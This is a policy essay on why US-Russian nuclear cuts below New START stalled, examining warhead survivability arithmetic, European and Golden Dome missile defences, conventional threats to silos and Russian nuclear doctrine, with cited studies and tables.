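The United States needs more warheads because it refuses to threaten cities. Keir Lieber and Press called this refusal a hidden driver of American requirements in the Atlantic Council's *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (2023), because the United States must be able to absorb an attack and then destroy hundreds of hardened military sites. In the exchange model, 508 warheads of a 1,550-warhead force survive, enough to attack 254 hardened sites with two warheads each. A 1,000-warhead force has 328 survivors, enough for only 164 sites.

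So a government that insisted on hitting 250 hardened sites after a surprise attack would need almost exactly New START's limit of 1,550 warheads, and 1,000 would be too few. This is the strongest argument for a floor near 1,550 that involves only two countries. But it depends heavily on the attack being a surprise. Obama considered a surprise disarming strike very unlikely, and in a crisis the United States could send more submarines to sea and disperse its bombers. If Russia also made the cuts, there would be fewer Russian weapons to target. These considerations may explain how Obama could keep counterforce and still offer to cut by a third.

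### Can submarines and mobile missiles stay hidden?

The calculations so far treat *a* as a choice, but it also depends on how well the other side can search. Press thinks that technology is making nuclear forces easier to destroy, partly through better accuracy. In the mid-1980s, half of the warheads from America's most advanced ballistic missile would have landed within 183 metres of the target. For America's current Minuteman III ICBM, the distance is about 120 metres. Press calculated that two Minuteman III warheads would have had a 79 percent chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985, compared with 96 percent now. That estimate leaves out newer fuzes, which adjust the height of the explosion and make the missiles even more effective.

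Submarine missiles improved even more. According to an ISSF review of Lieber and Press's work, nearly all American submarine missiles in 1985 would have missed a target as small and hard as a silo, and today none would. Attackers can also now send three or more warheads at one target, which they used to avoid because the first explosion could destroy the warheads behind it.

Accuracy is nonetheless a smaller danger than detection for a country that hides its weapons well. If it had 1,000 warheads and hid 30 percent of them, 447 would survive an attack at the 1985 odds and 328 at today's odds. If the attacker could also find the hidden warheads, 40 would survive at today's odds.

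Finding everything would mean tracking submarines and mobile missiles. Gottemoeller (2021), who led the American team that negotiated New START, wrote that Russia and China had sought to secure their second-strike forces partly with submarines but mostly with mobile missiles, which are hard to target because they keep moving. Drones can now watch one area for long periods, ground sensors can pick up vibrations and sounds, and radar satellites can follow moving vehicles. Until recently, these would have produced far more data than analysts could read in time. *AI and ISR*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that machine learning removes much of the protection this excess of data gave, because it is good at picking faint signals out of noise.

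Press warns against relying too much on submarines. He calls them "fail-deadly" because an enemy's breakthrough could turn the safest part of a country's force into the most vulnerable without that country finding out. During parts of the Cold War, the United States was tracking every Soviet submarine at sea, and Soviet leaders often did not know which side had the advantage. Press thinks the trend favours the searchers, but he does not claim that anyone can track American submarines this way today, and he says only a few Pentagon offices could judge the present balance. Some analysts reply that the hiding side can also use AI, to create false signals.

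Better sensors are a poor argument for keeping 1,550 warheads. If an attacker could find and strike every weapon as in the first table, 62 warheads would survive from a force of 1,550 and 40 from a force of 1,000, so the additional 550 warheads would add 22 survivors. A government worried about sensors would do better to spend its money on mobile launchers, quieter submarines and more places to hide. Press similarly recommends a varied force with some mobile weapons and some hardened ones, and considers today's American combination of ICBMs, submarines and bombers a good example. He describes it as modest in size and does not name a minimum number of warheads.

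He warns that "smaller is not always better", and that equal cuts no longer reliably make both sides safer. When only nuclear weapons could destroy hardened sites, a cut removed some of the attacker's weapons along with some of the defender's. Precise conventional weapons can now threaten some of the same sites, and a nuclear treaty does not remove those weapons.

### Would 1,000 have been too few?

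James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued in *Deterrence During Disarmament* (2011) that deep cuts, though widely feared, would not undermine a country's security, because the size of an arsenal has little bearing on how well it deters. The arithmetic supports this for two countries with 1,000 deployed warheads each. Even if an attacker could find 90 percent of the other's force, about 136 warheads would survive on average, more than the hundred bombs on a hundred cities that Bundy had considered "unthinkable".

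Some American officers objected to going below 1,550 warheads. General Kevin Chilton, who then commanded US nuclear forces, told the Senate in 2010 that this was the lowest level he could endorse, because he wanted to preserve a flexible and varied force. His judgement deserves weight, but it was about the missions assigned to US forces at the time, and Obama's 2013 guidance reduced those missions.

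Russia's position was weaker. If it could hide only a tenth of its warheads from an American attack, a cut from 1,550 to 1,000 would reduce the number that survived from 211 to 136. Those 136 could still destroy the United States as a functioning country if they reached their targets. A cut to 300 would leave Russia with 41, slightly fewer than the 44 planned American interceptors.

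## Could American missile defences have threatened a smaller Russian arsenal?

Warheads that survive a first strike still have to get past the other side's interceptors. American defences that could do little against a full-scale Russian attack might be more effective against the warheads Russia had left after an American first strike, especially if a treaty had already reduced its arsenal. From 2011 to 2013, Russian officials gave this as their main reason for refusing further nuclear cuts.

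### From the ABM Treaty to a shield in Europe

For thirty years the two countries had avoided the problem by banning most missile defences. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 prohibited nationwide systems and, after a 1974 amendment, limited each side to one site with up to 100 interceptors. A country that cannot protect its cities has little to gain from striking first, and its rival does not need extra missiles to overcome its defences. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would withdraw from the treaty, because he wanted protection from states such as North Korea and Iran that might acquire a few long-range missiles.

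The US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect in June 2002. The next day Russia abandoned START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned ICBMs with several warheads but had never entered into force. Three weeks earlier, though, Putin had signed the Moscow Treaty, with its lower ceiling on warheads, knowing that the ABM Treaty was about to end.

In 2007 the Bush administration proposed putting ten interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic to stop future Iranian missiles. Putin warned of "an inevitable arms race". Obama dropped that plan in September 2009 in favour of the European Phased Adaptive Approach, built around the Standard Missile-3 (SM-3), an interceptor that destroys a warhead in space by colliding with it. SM-3s are fired from navy ships with the Aegis radar and fire-control system, and the new plan added two sites on land. Sankaran, in *Missile Defense Against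 Iran Without Threatening Russia*, describes the four phases:

| Phase | Planned date | Interceptor | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2011 | SM-3 IA | Ship in the Mediterranean |
| 2 | 2015 | SM-3 IB | Romania |
| 3 | 2018 | SM-3 IIA (4.5 km per second) | Poland |
| 4 | 2020, later 2022 | SM-3 IIB (5.5 km per second) | Poland |

Russia cautiously welcomed this plan and signed New START less than seven months later. It objected more strongly as the details came out, above all to the fourth phase.

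### Lisbon, sectors and guarantees

In Lisbon in November 2010, NATO leaders made it a NATO task to defend all the alliance's European territory against missiles, and invited Russia to cooperate. Medvedev proposed splitting Europe into two sectors. Russia would shoot down missiles crossing one and NATO those crossing the other, and the two would have equal authority over launches.

NATO wanted two separate systems that would share information. Its governments cited Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, and argued that the alliance alone was responsible for defending its members. Medvedev's plan would have given NATO less reason to put interceptors near the flight paths of Russian missiles, but it could have left some members relying on Russian interceptors.

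Russia then demanded a legally binding guarantee that the European system would not target its strategic missiles, backed by what it called military-technical criteria. Sankaran found only one public explanation of these criteria, from a group of Russian experts in 2012. The experts wanted changes to the missile defence radars' software, Russian observers at the sites, and a ban on Aegis ships in waters near the likely paths of Russian missiles, with some way to monitor all of these measures.

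On 23 November 2011 Medvedev said that, without a guarantee, Russia would switch on an early-warning radar in Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, and give its missiles better means of penetrating defences, according to OSW's *Russia is threatening to respond to the US missile shield in Europe* (2011). The armed forces would also prepare to disable the shield's data and guidance systems. If these measures were not enough, Russia would put Iskander missiles, which have a range of up to 500 kilometres, in Kaliningrad to attack the shield's sites. The broadcaster RFE/RL reported that Medvedev also threatened to leave New START.

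A White House spokesman replied the same day that the United States would not limit its plans, according to AFP's *Medvedev threatens missile deployment on EU borders* (2011). The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Medvedev’s Statement on Missile Defense Might Postpone Russia Dialogue Until 2013* described the announcement as less alarming than it sounded and interpreted it as a decision to postpone serious talks until after the American election. Russia stayed in New START. Medvedev called the measures for disabling the shield's data systems "adequate, effective, and low-cost" in the statement reprinted by the Atlantic Council. If that was true, Russia could counter the European system more cheaply than by keeping 500 extra warheads.

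### Why Washington refused

Russia was asking to be told when Aegis ships entered certain waters and when an interceptor reached a certain speed. In March 2012 Ellen Tauscher, Obama's special envoy for missile defence, replied that the United States would not accept limits on the capabilities or numbers of its defences, or on where it sent the ships, which had many other jobs. A speed limit low enough to reassure Russia would probably also have ruled out the fourth phase.

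The Senate was another obstacle. Its resolution approving New START rejected any limits on missile defence, and the treaty passed with only six votes more than the required two-thirds. Pifer wrote for Brookings that the Kremlin knew the Senate would never approve a legal guarantee.

Tauscher instead offered a public political statement, with no legal force, that the defences were not aimed at Russia. This would have required the United States to give up nothing and reassured Russia very little, because a defence can switch targets in minutes. The technical criteria would have made the guarantee somewhat more meaningful, but Washington was unwilling to accept them. Even a treaty would have protected Russia only as long as the United States stayed in it, and Bush had left the ABM Treaty on six months' notice.

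### The cancelled fourth phase

On 15 March 2013 Defence Secretary Chuck Hagel cancelled the fourth phase. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Shifts Gears on Missile Defense* said this removed "a major roadblock" to further nuclear cuts. A month later a State Department official confirmed that the United States would neither develop nor buy the SM-3 IIB, which had not been built. Obama sent Putin a letter about missile defence and nuclear arsenals. American officials also offered to exchange interceptor plans, an offer Ryabkov later found insufficient.

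Ryabkov first told a Moscow newspaper that the change was "not a concession to Russia" and that Russia's objections remained, according to The Express Tribune's *Russia sees 'no concession' in US missile defence move*. Three days later he was milder and welcomed further dialogue. Lavrov said in April that Russia was still studying the American proposals but that cooperation would need "clear-cut guarantees". Russia promised a counterproposal, but Nikolai Patrushev, the secretary of its Security Council, arrived in Washington in May without one.

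Pifer concluded that missile defence had been an excuse. He wrote that once the Americans had removed the part of the plan that drew the loudest protests, Moscow found "a new pretext" in the arsenals of other countries. Rogozin's statements support this conclusion. In April, according to the Arms Control Association's *Missile Defense Talks Resume*, he said that Russia had worked out how to penetrate the American shield and that the shield posed "no military threat". Two months later he cited the same defences in objecting to Obama's offer. Voitolovsky, an analyst quoted in The Moscow Times' *US Scraps Missile Defense Opposed by Kremlin*, said within days of the cancellation that strategic cuts were "currently not on the agenda".

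Russia may still have had reason to worry after the fourth phase was cancelled. American officials insisted that they had cancelled it because Congress had cut its funding and the interceptor was running late, not because of Russian objections, and a later Congress could restore the money. Hagel also announced 14 more interceptors for Alaska, which raised the number able to hit a strategic warhead from 30 to 44, and the third phase in Poland went ahead. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The New US Plans for Missile Defense* warned that Russia still had technical and political concerns about the revised plans. Medvedev's worry was about systems that did not yet exist. He said that year that he did not want politicians in 2019 or 2020 to make decisions that would restart the arms race.

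Russia's behaviour in 2013 fits Pifer's reading better. If Russia had wanted smaller arsenals but feared future interceptors, it would have had good reason to say which limits it needed after the United States cancelled the fourth phase. But the cancellation was a poor test of whether Russia would have accepted a binding limit, since nobody offered one.

### What an interceptor in Poland can reach

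Russian ICBMs bound for the United States fly north over the Arctic, away from Poland, and reach around 7 kilometres per second by the time their engines burn out, faster than any SM-3. An interceptor in Poland therefore cannot catch one from behind, so it has to launch early and fly fast enough to cross the missile's path ahead of it.

The National Research Council's *Making Sense of Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012), which Congress had requested, found that interceptors based in Europe and slower than 5.0 kilometres per second could not engage Russia's ICBMs or submarine-launched missiles. The National Academies' follow-up, *Regional Ballistic Missile Defense in the Context of Strategic Stability* (2021), calculated that an interceptor in Poland would have to fly faster than 5.5 kilometres per second to reach an ICBM travelling from Vypolzovo, in western Russia, to Washington. The SM-3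 IIA is too slow by either figure. The SM-3 IIB would have been right at the threshold, which helps explain why the Russians singled it out.

Sankaran also modelled delays in launching the interceptor. An SM-3 IIB launched at the same instant as the Russian missile could reach ICBMs from five sites in western Russia, but not from at least nine others. With a delay of more than 45 seconds, it could not reach any of them. Satellites need about 30 seconds to detect a launch, and Russian experts thought the best-placed radar, in northern Norway, would begin tracking after 140 seconds. Computing an intercept point would take another 15 seconds, so the interceptor would have launched after 155 seconds, nearly two minutes too late. Some of those Russian experts agreed publicly that the European system would have no significant effect on Russia's ICBMs.

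Russia had more reason to worry about interceptors on ships, because ships can move closer. Sankaran found that faster interceptors on ships in the North Sea and the Barents Sea could have hit Russian ICBMs if new tracking satellites had cut the delay. The Pentagon planned both the satellites and the faster interceptor, then cancelled them. Early designs for the interceptor used a liquid fuel too dangerous for ships. Butt and Postol (2011) had argued in a report for the Federation of American Scientists that Russia's concern about what the planned system might become had a technical basis.

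An American test in November 2020 strengthened that concern. A destroyer near Hawaii used an SM-3 IIA, the third-phase interceptor, to destroy a target built to imitate an ICBM. The ship was waiting near the end of the target's flight, so the interceptor did not have to chase the target, and the result does not contradict the findings about Poland. But it meant that the interceptor, which Washington had presented as a defence against Iranian missiles, might also stop strategic warheads if ships carried it close to the American coast. Because the United States has dozens of Aegis ships, a Russian planner could no longer count only the 44 interceptors in Alaska and California.

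### Decoys

An interceptor must tell a warhead from decoys as well as reach it. A long-range missile spends most of its flight in space after its engines burn out. There is no air there to slow a light balloon, so it follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and the attacker can release many such decoys. The National Research Council called telling warheads from decoys the most formidable challenge for this kind of defence and concluded that no practical system could avoid it.

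The study recommended combining high-resolution radars with heat sensors on the interceptor, and leaving time to see what the first shot had hit before firing a second. According to the study, this could keep the United States generally ahead of North Korea and Iran. It did not recommend trying to stop a large Russian attack, which it described as impractical because Russia could send more warheads than the defence could handle.

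Critics thought even the limited version was too optimistic. In *Ballistic Missile Defense*, George Lewis and Theodore Postol (2012) argued that the proposed radars were far too small to pick out warheads, and Wright (2012), in *Garwin Comments on National Academies' Missile Defense Report*, found their argument convincing. In the Arms Control Association's *Report Critiques U.S. Missile Defense*, Philip Coyle, who ran the Pentagon's weapons testing office in the 1990s, called this task, known as discrimination, "the Holy Grail", but said "no one really knows how to find it".

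If they were right, Russia had even less to fear than the study implied. Postol also defended Russia's concern about the European system. His two positions are compatible because an interceptor can be fast enough to reach a warhead but hit a decoy balloon instead.

The interceptors in Alaska and California had a poor test record by March 2013. They had not hit a target since 2008 and had missed twice in 2010. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018* (2019) found that no test of the system through 2018 had included realistic decoys, not even the kind North Korea might use.

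### How many warheads would get through?

This calculation favours the defence by assuming that Russia uses no decoys and that every interceptor is in the right place. In the exchange model, with 30 percent of the warheads hidden, Russian forces of 1,550, 1,000 and 300 warheads have 508, 328 and 98 left after an American first strike. Russia then fires all the surviving warheads. The United States fires two interceptors at each warhead, and each interceptor has a 50 percent chance of hitting, so a warhead has a one in four chance of getting past both.

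Forty-four interceptors can engage 22 warheads and destroy 16 or 17 of them. Five hundred can engage 250 and destroy about 188.

| Russian warheads before the attack | Left after a first strike | Arriving past 44 interceptors | Arriving past 500 interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,550 | 508 | 492 | 321 |
| 1,000 | 328 | 312 | 141 |
| 300 | 98 | 82 | 25 |

*Averages, with two interceptors for each warhead. Illustrative. In the last case the defence needs only 196 of its 500 interceptors. If it fired the others too, about three warheads would arrive.*

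The missile defences that the United States had or planned in 2013 gave Russia no good reason to refuse a cut to 1,000 warheads. They would have stopped about 5 percent of a weakened Russian retaliatory strike, leaving more than 300 warheads to explode on American territory. Even if Russia could have hidden only a tenth of its warheads, about 120 would have got through. Russia had 68 interceptors around Moscow, more than the United States planned to have for its whole territory, and American officials did not treat them as an obstacle to further cuts.

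Five hundred interceptors, however, would make cuts riskier for Russia. A first strike destroys a share of the force, but the interceptors could stop up to 188 warheads whatever the size of the force. Cutting the arsenal by a third, from 1,550 to 1,000, would therefore reduce the number of warheads arriving by more than half, from 321 to 141. If only a tenth of the force were hidden, 34 would arrive from an arsenal of 1,000. A cautious Russian general could reasonably treat an arsenal of that size as the minimum.

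Decoys would cancel most of this effect. If each warhead travelled with four balloons that the defence could not distinguish from it, only one in five of the objects targeted would be a warhead. Five hundred interceptors would then destroy about 38 warheads instead of 188, and a Russian force of 1,000 would still land about 290.

### Golden Dome

In 2012 US missile defences were not intended to stop a large Russian attack. President Donald Trump changed that policy in January 2025 with an executive order for a shield against missiles "from peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". The programme, now called Golden Dome, includes interceptors in orbit that would attack missiles in the first few minutes of flight, before they can release their warheads and decoys.

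Cost estimates vary with what the shield has to do. Trump announced a figure of $175 billion in May 2025, and General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, has since put it at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimated $1.2 trillion over twenty years for a system that would broadly meet the executive order. Guetlein says outside estimates rest on a misunderstanding of the design, but the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on it.

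Satellites in low orbit keep moving, so at any moment most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* explains that the budget office's design needs 7,800 orbiting interceptors to engage just ten missiles at once, and that each interceptor lasts about five years. If Russia had 328 surviving warheads, four to a missile, it could fire 82 missiles together. If the number of interceptors needed rose in proportion, engaging them all would take about 64,000 and cost some $1.4 trillion before the first replacements. The budget office concluded that Russia could overwhelm its much smaller design with existing forces, although Russia might still build more missiles to be sure.

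The Pentagon's current aims are more modest than those in the order. Guetlein said in September 2026 that the first stage, due in 2028, would defend mainly against attacks by smaller states and surprise strikes on American leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A second stage with newer technology would follow by 2035. Twelve companies have passed ground tests for the orbiting interceptors, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027.

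Funding is less certain. Congress provided nearly $25 billion in 2025, but the Pentagon requested most of the 2027 funds through a special budget bill that may never pass. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reported in November that Senate appropriators had offered an extra $9.4 billion through the ordinary budget and demanded an independent cost estimate.

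Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, do not expect any defence to be able to stop a major Russian or Chinese attack in the foreseeable future. They doubt that a defence could accomplish even smaller missions, since a limited coercive strike by either country might involve a dozen missiles and 60 warheads.

Moscow and Beijing have nonetheless made the programme a central complaint. In May 2025 Putin and Xi Jinping accused the United States of seeking a first-strike capability and said its plans created "hardly surmountable obstacles" to nuclear arms control. *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique* (Liang, 2025) notes that this was much more specific than their earlier statements. The two leaders described a scenario in which the United States would strike their nuclear forces with conventional weapons, or a mix of conventional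 and nuclear ones, and Golden Dome would then intercept a "radically weakened retaliatory strike". *Xi and Putin unite to criticise US* (Lee and Wang, 2026) reports that they repeated in May 2026 that the programme threatened strategic stability.

Golden Dome shows that Russian officials were right not to rely on American assurances about the purpose of future defences. A political statement in 2012 that the shield was not aimed at Russia would have lasted at most until a president disagreed with it. But this was a better reason to keep a way out of a new treaty than to refuse one. When Russia signed New START, it declared that it might withdraw if American defences grew enough to threaten its forces, and the treaty required only three months' notice. It could have attached the same condition to a limit of 1,000 deployed warheads. Orbiting interceptors would take years to build, and Russia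 could have watched the work and put several hundred stored warheads back on its missiles in the meantime.

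## Why did Russia tie nuclear cuts to conventional weapons?

In 2025, Putin and Xi described an attack in which American conventional weapons could destroy much of a nuclear force before missile defences intercepted any surviving missiles. Russian analysts had worried about conventional strikes on their missile silos since at least 1999, when NATO bombed Yugoslavia. Around the end of Bill Clinton's presidency, his deputy secretary of state learned of Russian calculations that the United States would be able to destroy 90 percent of Russia's strategic arsenal by combining nuclear and precision weapons.

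Moscow also connected the two kinds of weapons because NATO's conventional forces were much stronger than Russia's, and Russia relied on nuclear weapons to make up the difference. Limits on accurate missiles would help if those missiles threaten Russian silos. But as long as Russia's army is too weak to stop NATO, Moscow has a reason to keep its shorter-range nuclear weapons, however many long-range ones each side has.

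### Prompt strike and cruise missiles

The prompt global strike project that Lavrov complained about in 2013 dates from 2003. That year the Pentagon decided it needed non-nuclear weapons that could hit distant targets within about an hour, even where it had no forces nearby, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Conventional Prompt Global Strike and Long-Range Ballistic Missiles* (2017). In 2006 the Bush administration announced plans to put conventional warheads on Trident submarine missiles. Members of Congress feared that Russia might mistake one of these for a nuclear missile and fire back, and the Pentagon dropped the idea.

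The United States turned instead to boost-glide weapons. A rocket accelerates the weapon to many times the speed of sound, after which it glides through the upper atmosphere and can change course. Acton (2013), in a summary of his study *Silver Bullet?*, wrote that virtually all the research money was going to a glider with a range of about 8,000 kilometres, which might be ready in the 2020s. He found four uses under consideration: stopping a country such as North Korea from using its nuclear weapons, destroying anti-satellite weapons (particularly China's), suppressing defences that kept American forces out of a combat zone, and killing terrorists. Attacking Russian missiles was not among them. But Acton complained that the programme's goals were ill defined, so a Russian planner had little reason to trust the list.

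The US Navy already had thousands of Tomahawk cruise missiles on its ships and submarines. Tomahawks fly low and slower than sound, and the latest version takes nearly two hours to cover its full range of 1,600 kilometres. Precision weapons also made up a growing share of the munitions American forces used, rising from 8 percent in the 1991 Gulf War to 60 percent in the 2003 war in Iraq, according to Arbatov's *Conventional Strategic Arms*.

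A month before Obama's Berlin speech, Russia's top general, Valery Gerasimov, said that deeper nuclear cuts should require parallel cuts in precision weapons, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Skeptical of Any Deeper Nuclear Cuts* (2013). The Moscow Times (2013) reported that on the day of the speech, Putin said these weapons were "approaching the level of strategic nuclear arms" in striking power. In December he told parliament that Russia was watching the development of a "mass disarming strike", according to Interfax.

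In 2014, Putin said that if countries gave up nuclear weapons or cut them radically, the countries leading in precision weapons would gain a clear military advantage, and a pre-emptive strike might become tempting. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2014) replied that prompt-strike weapons would be far less effective than nuclear ones against hardened targets such as silos.

### Can a conventional missile destroy a silo?

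A conventional explosion is so much weaker than a nuclear one that it has to happen within a few metres of the silo. Suppose half the missiles fired at a target land within c metres of it, and an explosion within R metres destroys it. One missile then succeeds with probability:

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/c)²)

Eugene Miasnikov, an arms control researcher near Moscow, set R at 4.5 metres. In slides from January 2013, Miasnikov (2013), in *Counterforce Capabilities of Conventional Strategic Arms*, worked out how many missiles an attacker would need for each silo:

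| Half the missiles land within | Missiles for a 90% chance | Missiles for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1 | 1 |
| 3 m | 2 | 3 |
| 5 m | 5 | 9 |
| 10 m | 17 | 33 |

The US government says its precision weapons are accurate to within 3 metres. By Miasnikov's figures, an attack on 150 silos would therefore require at most 450 missiles.

The American analyst Dennis Gormley argued in 2009 that Tomahawks posed no threat to silos, because their warheads were too weak and they could reach only nine of Russia's 14 ICBM areas. *Strategic Conventional Weapons and Stability* (Miasnikov 2012) agreed that blast alone would not destroy a silo but pointed to shaped charges, which drive a jet of metal through armour. Anti-tank missiles with warheads of a few kilograms can pierce more than a metre of armour, and the covers of Russia's older silos are 1 to 1.8 metres thick. Gormley had also assumed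 that American submarines would stay 200 miles offshore. Miasnikov doubted that the Russian navy could detect them even close to the coast, where their missiles would be within range of every silo.

Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, was sceptical of Miasnikov's method because extra shielding or a layer of soil over the cover might protect the silo from a direct hit. He found it more promising to use a cruise missile that burrows into the ground beside the silo before exploding, which would shake the silo sideways hard enough to wreck the missile inside. He calculated that a Tomahawk could do this from about 6 metres outside the wall.

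Snyder estimates that if half the missiles land within 3 metres of their target, one Tomahawk would have a 99.8 percent chance of destroying the missile in a Russian silo. The JASSM, a smaller cruise missile launched from aircraft, would have a 92 percent chance. He estimates an 89 percent chance for what is probably the most common warhead in American nuclear war plans. Under his least favourable assumptions, the Tomahawk's chance falls to 80 percent, the figure the exchange model uses for a nuclear warhead, and the JASSM's falls to 59 percent.

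Acton (2015) estimated that the gliders Russian officials complained about most would be less effective against silos than existing non-nuclear weapons. Sanchez (2025), in *The Counter-Silo Capabilities of Conventional Prompt Strike Weapons*, found that the gliders could match nuclear missiles, but only if they are as accurate as their designers intend.

Russia's complaint about the threat to its silos looks better founded now than it did in 2013, when there was much less published evidence. But such an attack might not work in practice. Hundreds of cruise missiles would have to fly over Russia, perhaps for more than an hour, and if Russia detected them it could fire its ICBMs before they arrived. Snyder acknowledges that nobody outside government knows how well the missiles would perform against Russian air defences or without satellite navigation. He also thinks a surprise attack in peacetime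 is far less likely than one that grows out of a conventional war, when Russian forces would presumably be on alert.

### Mobile launchers and submarines

Mobile launchers are much harder to target than silos. Acton cited the 1991 Gulf War, when American aircraft flew almost 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles without a single confirmed kill. Surveillance aircraft could find launchers better today, but Acton pointed out that if aircraft could survive over the launchers, arming the aircraft would be cheaper than firing a missile from thousands of kilometres away. If aircraft could not survive there, the United States would need a worldwide network of radar satellites, which would probably cost about ten times as much as the prompt-strike weapons. Washington had repeatedly cancelled plans for such a network.

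Russia's geography also helps protect its nuclear forces. The Russian International Affairs Council notes that mobile ICBMs can disperse over wide areas, often under forest, and that missile submarines can patrol in Russia's coastal waters. Neither a Tomahawk nor a glider can attack a submarine at sea. Submarines in port and launchers in their garages are easy targets, so the danger to Russia depends heavily on how much of its force it disperses in a crisis.

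In the exchange model, conventional missiles act like extra warheads that no treaty counts. If each side has 1,000 nuclear warheads, 30 percent of them hidden, and the attacker adds 1,000 conventional missiles, each as effective as a nuclear warhead, the number of defending warheads that survive falls from 392 to 309, or 21 percent. With 1,550 warheads on each side, the same 1,000 missiles reduce the survivors from 608 to 496, or 18 percent. Cutting to 1,000 warheads therefore makes the conventional missiles only slightly more dangerous. In both cases, almost all the warheads that survive the combined attack are ones the attacker could not find.

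Conventional missiles create one problem that the model leaves out. An attacker could use them without starting a nuclear war, and Russia would then have to decide whether to start one. This is probably what Putin meant by a strike becoming "tempting". But Russia would face that choice whether it had 1,550 warheads or 1,000.

### Why there was no deal on precision weapons

New START counted conventional warheads on long-range ballistic missiles, but the Pentagon had given up its plan to build such weapons, and the treaty did not limit cruise missiles. It was also looser than its predecessor, START, which kept counting bombers and missile submarines after the United States converted them to conventional missions. Under New START, the treaty stopped covering the B-1B bomber fleet once the last aircraft lost its nuclear role, and the United States could then base B-1Bs abroad without telling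 Russia. According to Sanchez, the United States has argued that gliders also fell outside the limits because they do not follow a ballistic path for most of their flight.

Miasnikov suggested modest remedies, including exchanging information about sea-launched cruise missiles and limiting where submarines could patrol. He also welcomed Acton's proposal that American and Russian experts study the threat to silos together, although he doubted they would agree. But he admitted Moscow preferred to stay vague about which bombers and cruise missiles it considered strategic. This vagueness made serious negotiations harder and suited the Russian government, which was in no hurry to hold them.

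The American position was no more flexible. The Senate's resolution approving New START ruled out negotiations on long-range conventional weapons, while the Russian ratification resolution demanded them, according to *A Non Ideological Reframing of US Russian Arms Control Agenda* (2016). In *Strategic Dialogue*, Arbatov (2013) considered the key to ending the impasse to be an agreement on these weapons rather than on missile defence. If he was right, the Senate had made the impasse very difficult to end before Obama spoke in Berlin.

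### NATO's stronger forces

Around 2010, NATO's members together had more than three times as many troops as Russia and spent at least ten times as much on defence. Russia defeated Georgia in 2008, but its forces performed badly enough that the government began a sweeping military reform and a 20-trillion-rouble rearmament programme. The short-range Iskander was the only one of Russia's planned new precision missiles in service by 2010.

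The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which was meant to prevent such an imbalance, had stopped working. It gave NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact equal ceilings, including 20,000 tanks each. By 2004 the Soviet Union's former allies in the pact had joined NATO. A revised version signed in 1999 would have replaced the ceilings for each bloc with national ones, but NATO governments refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in the 1990 treaty in December 2007 and formally left in 2023.

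The conventional threat to Russia was smaller than troop totals suggest. NATO's forces were spread across two continents, European armies were shrinking, and the United States shipped its last tanks out of Germany in the spring of 2013. Russian planners worried more about an air campaign like the one against Yugoslavia than about an invasion. Such a campaign could wreck Russia's infrastructure and military bases without giving Moscow an obvious moment to respond with nuclear weapons.

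### Russian nuclear doctrine

The Soviet Union had pledged never to use nuclear weapons first. Russia dropped the pledge in 1993, and since 2000 its published doctrine has described when it might respond to a conventional attack with nuclear weapons.

| Document | Conventional attack that could bring a nuclear response |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Large-scale aggression in situations "critical to the national security" of Russia |
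| 2010 and 2014 | Aggression that threatens the very existence of the state |
| 2020 | The same, or an attack on critical sites that would disrupt a nuclear response |
| 2024 | Aggression that critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus, a massive air or missile attack crossing the border, or an attack on critical sites that would disrupt a nuclear response |

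In 2010, Russia tightened its stated conditions for using nuclear weapons as it began to rebuild its army. It loosened them in 2024, after more than two years of full-scale war in Ukraine. Kristensen and colleagues consider it unclear whether the 2024 change altered Russia's military plans. In the clauses on air attacks and critical sites, Russia also addresses the disarming strike directly by threatening to use nuclear weapons before it loses its nuclear forces.

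American officials and many outside scholars disagree about how early Russia would use these weapons. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Trump administration said Russia planned to "escalate to de-escalate", firing a few nuclear weapons early in a war to make NATO back down. Some evidence supports this. In the late 1990s Russian military theorists argued that limited nuclear strikes could make up for a weak army, and a 1999 exercise simulated attacks with nuclear cruise missiles. *The evolution of Russian nuclear doctrine*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a range of nuclear options that Russia developed for use in a regional war to offset its conventional disadvantages.

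Critics reply that much of this evidence dates from a time when Russia had no good conventional alternative. The defence minister said the 1999 exercise rehearsed nuclear use after all conventional defences had failed. In 2009 a senior official announced that the next doctrine would allow pre-emptive nuclear strikes, but the published text did not, and Putin said in 2018 that Russia had no provision for them. Fink, Rosa-Hernandez and Overfield (2024), in *Moscow Does Not Believe in Tears*, found that some Russian experts outside the government have called for a nuclear strike on Europe and a pre-emptive doctrine. Their calls for such a doctrine suggest that they do not believe Russia already has one.

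The critics' account fits the published documents better, at least up to 2020, though outsiders cannot check Russia's secret plans. Whether Russia would use nonstrategic weapons early or only as a last resort, it keeps them because of NATO's conventional forces, so an offer to cut American nonstrategic weapons gives it little reason to give up its own.

### The shorter-range weapons Washington wanted to limit

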